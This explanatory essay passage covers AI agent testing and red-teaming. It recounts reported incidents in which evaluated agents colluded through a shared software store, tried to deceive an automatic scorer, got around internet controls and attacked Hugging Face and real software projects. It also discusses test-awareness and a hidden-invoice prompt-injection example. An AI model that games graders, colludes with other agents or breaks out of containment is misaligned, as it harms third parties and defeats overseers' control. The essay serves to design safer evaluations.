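In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how this happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. ExploitGym's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the weakness the agent had to exploit could not be exploited.

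Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They all installed software from the same internal store, where some noticed traces of other agents. One left messages there, and others found them. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags for their tasks. But they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents' reasoning shows that they joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

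Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees with their report on the main facts. It states that the models operated under reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

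Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, the evaluation was more dangerous than ordinary use would have been, because examiners remove safeguards to see what a model does without them.

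AISI, an institute that specialises in such tests, had a similar accident. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation, some of them directed at real people and organisations. In one case, an agent offered malicious code to a real software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. Two of the 19 actions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest from Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI explains that AISI had left the internet connected so that the agents could download tools, and that it had named several systems as out of scope. AISI later restricted internet access and added live monitoring, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

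A test environment can be misconfigured even when it is disconnected from the internet. Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later offline AISI test in which a configuration error gave the models more access inside the simulated network than the researchers had intended. Examiners should therefore try to break out of a test environment themselves before they put an agent in it.

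A refund agent is much less likely to hack a software platform, but it could harm people during a test in simpler ways. A red team that works on a copy of the payment system may forget that the agent's email account is real. Shadow operation carries the same risk because the agent reads real invoices, and a hidden instruction in one could make it send customers' addresses to a stranger even though its payment tool is disconnected. The company should block all outgoing connections at the network level, use passwords that don't work on real systems, and give each copy of the agent its own storage. Someone with the power to stop the test should also watch it. The impossible ExploitGym tasks suggest that the test should also let an agent pass by reporting that it can't do the job.

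### Agents that recognise a test

According to AISI, the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. The evaluator Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of it.

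The clues can be hard to remove. In April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sealed test environment. Despite the researchers' precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

An agent that recognises a test may behave the same as usual, better because it expects a grade, or worse because it believes that nobody can get hurt. Better behaviour matters more for a certificate than worse behaviour. Suppose an agent recognises 41 per cent of its test cases, behaves perfectly in those, and treats the others as real. A measured breach rate of 1 per cent would then mean a true rate of 1.7 per cent. If the test had 300 cases and no breaches, only 177 cases would count, and the upper bound on the breach rate would rise from 1 to 1.7 per cent. If the agent recognised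 every case, a clean record would provide no evidence of how it behaves at work.

Nobody can yet make this correction with confidence. One of the main measures in OpenAI's system card counts only what a model writes in its *chain of thought*, the working notes it produces before answering, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. A company can instead look for an effect on behaviour by giving the agent pairs of cases that differ only in how artificial they look. If the agent refuses a false claim from "Test Customer 4" but pays the same claim from a customer with a normal name and order history, its results on artificial cases are not evidence of how it will handle real ones.

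In shadow operation, the case itself contains no clue that the agent is being tested, because the customer, the misspelt letter and the blurred photograph are all real. But the agent may notice that its instructions mention a trial, or that refunds it "sent" yesterday never appeared in the ledger.

Developers can do something similar with past work. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence about programming work than a test with a contrived temptation, but OpenAI also warns in the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

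Few real cases contain an attack, so they show little about how the agent would handle one. The company can combine the two methods by adding red-team invoices, formatted like genuine ones, to the stream that the agent processes in shadow operation. The agent then has less reason to suspect a test, and the red team sees how it handles a hostile document amid its normal workload.

### Turning findings into limits

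Red-teaming can't be exhaustive. AISI knew to look for supply-chain attacks partly because of earlier incidents, and it says that how to find failures no previous model has displayed is an urgent and open technical question. A clean red-team result therefore proves little, but a single successful attack proves that the failure is possible, which 300 normal invoices can't rule out. This makes red-team results much better grounds for reducing an agent's authority than for extending it.

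A rule that any successful attack disqualifies the agent would go too far. Nearly every model in the 2025 study would have failed it, and many human clerks would too. The company has to ask what an attacker gains and whether something other than the agent's judgement can prevent it. The entries below are illustrations:

| Finding | Effect on the agent's authority |
|---|---|
| A hidden sentence redirects a supplier payment | The agent only drafts payments until the payment system rejects any account that staff have not verified |
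| A customer talks the agent into a second refund | The payment system blocks repeat refunds on an order, and the agent keeps its 200-euro limit |
| The agent uses a password it found to finish a task | The company suspends its authority over staff accounts and reviews every tool it can reach |
| No attack succeeds in 80 hours | The agent's authority stays as it is |

Retraining the agent to ignore that sentence is a weaker remedy, because the next attacker will word the attack differently. If the company does retrain the agent, the red team should test it again with new variants as well as the original.

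The company can assume that an attack nobody has found yet will work, and calculate the loss. An agent that pays up to 200 euros a time, 400 times a day, could lose 80,000 euros in a day if an attacker controlled every decision, and more if it worked faster than usual. If genuine refunds rarely exceed 20,000 euros a day, a daily cap of 25,000 in the payment system limits that loss to 25,000 euros a day and seldom delays a real customer. A criminal who could take that much each day would spend more than an afternoon trying, so the cap also helps the company decide how long the red team should work.
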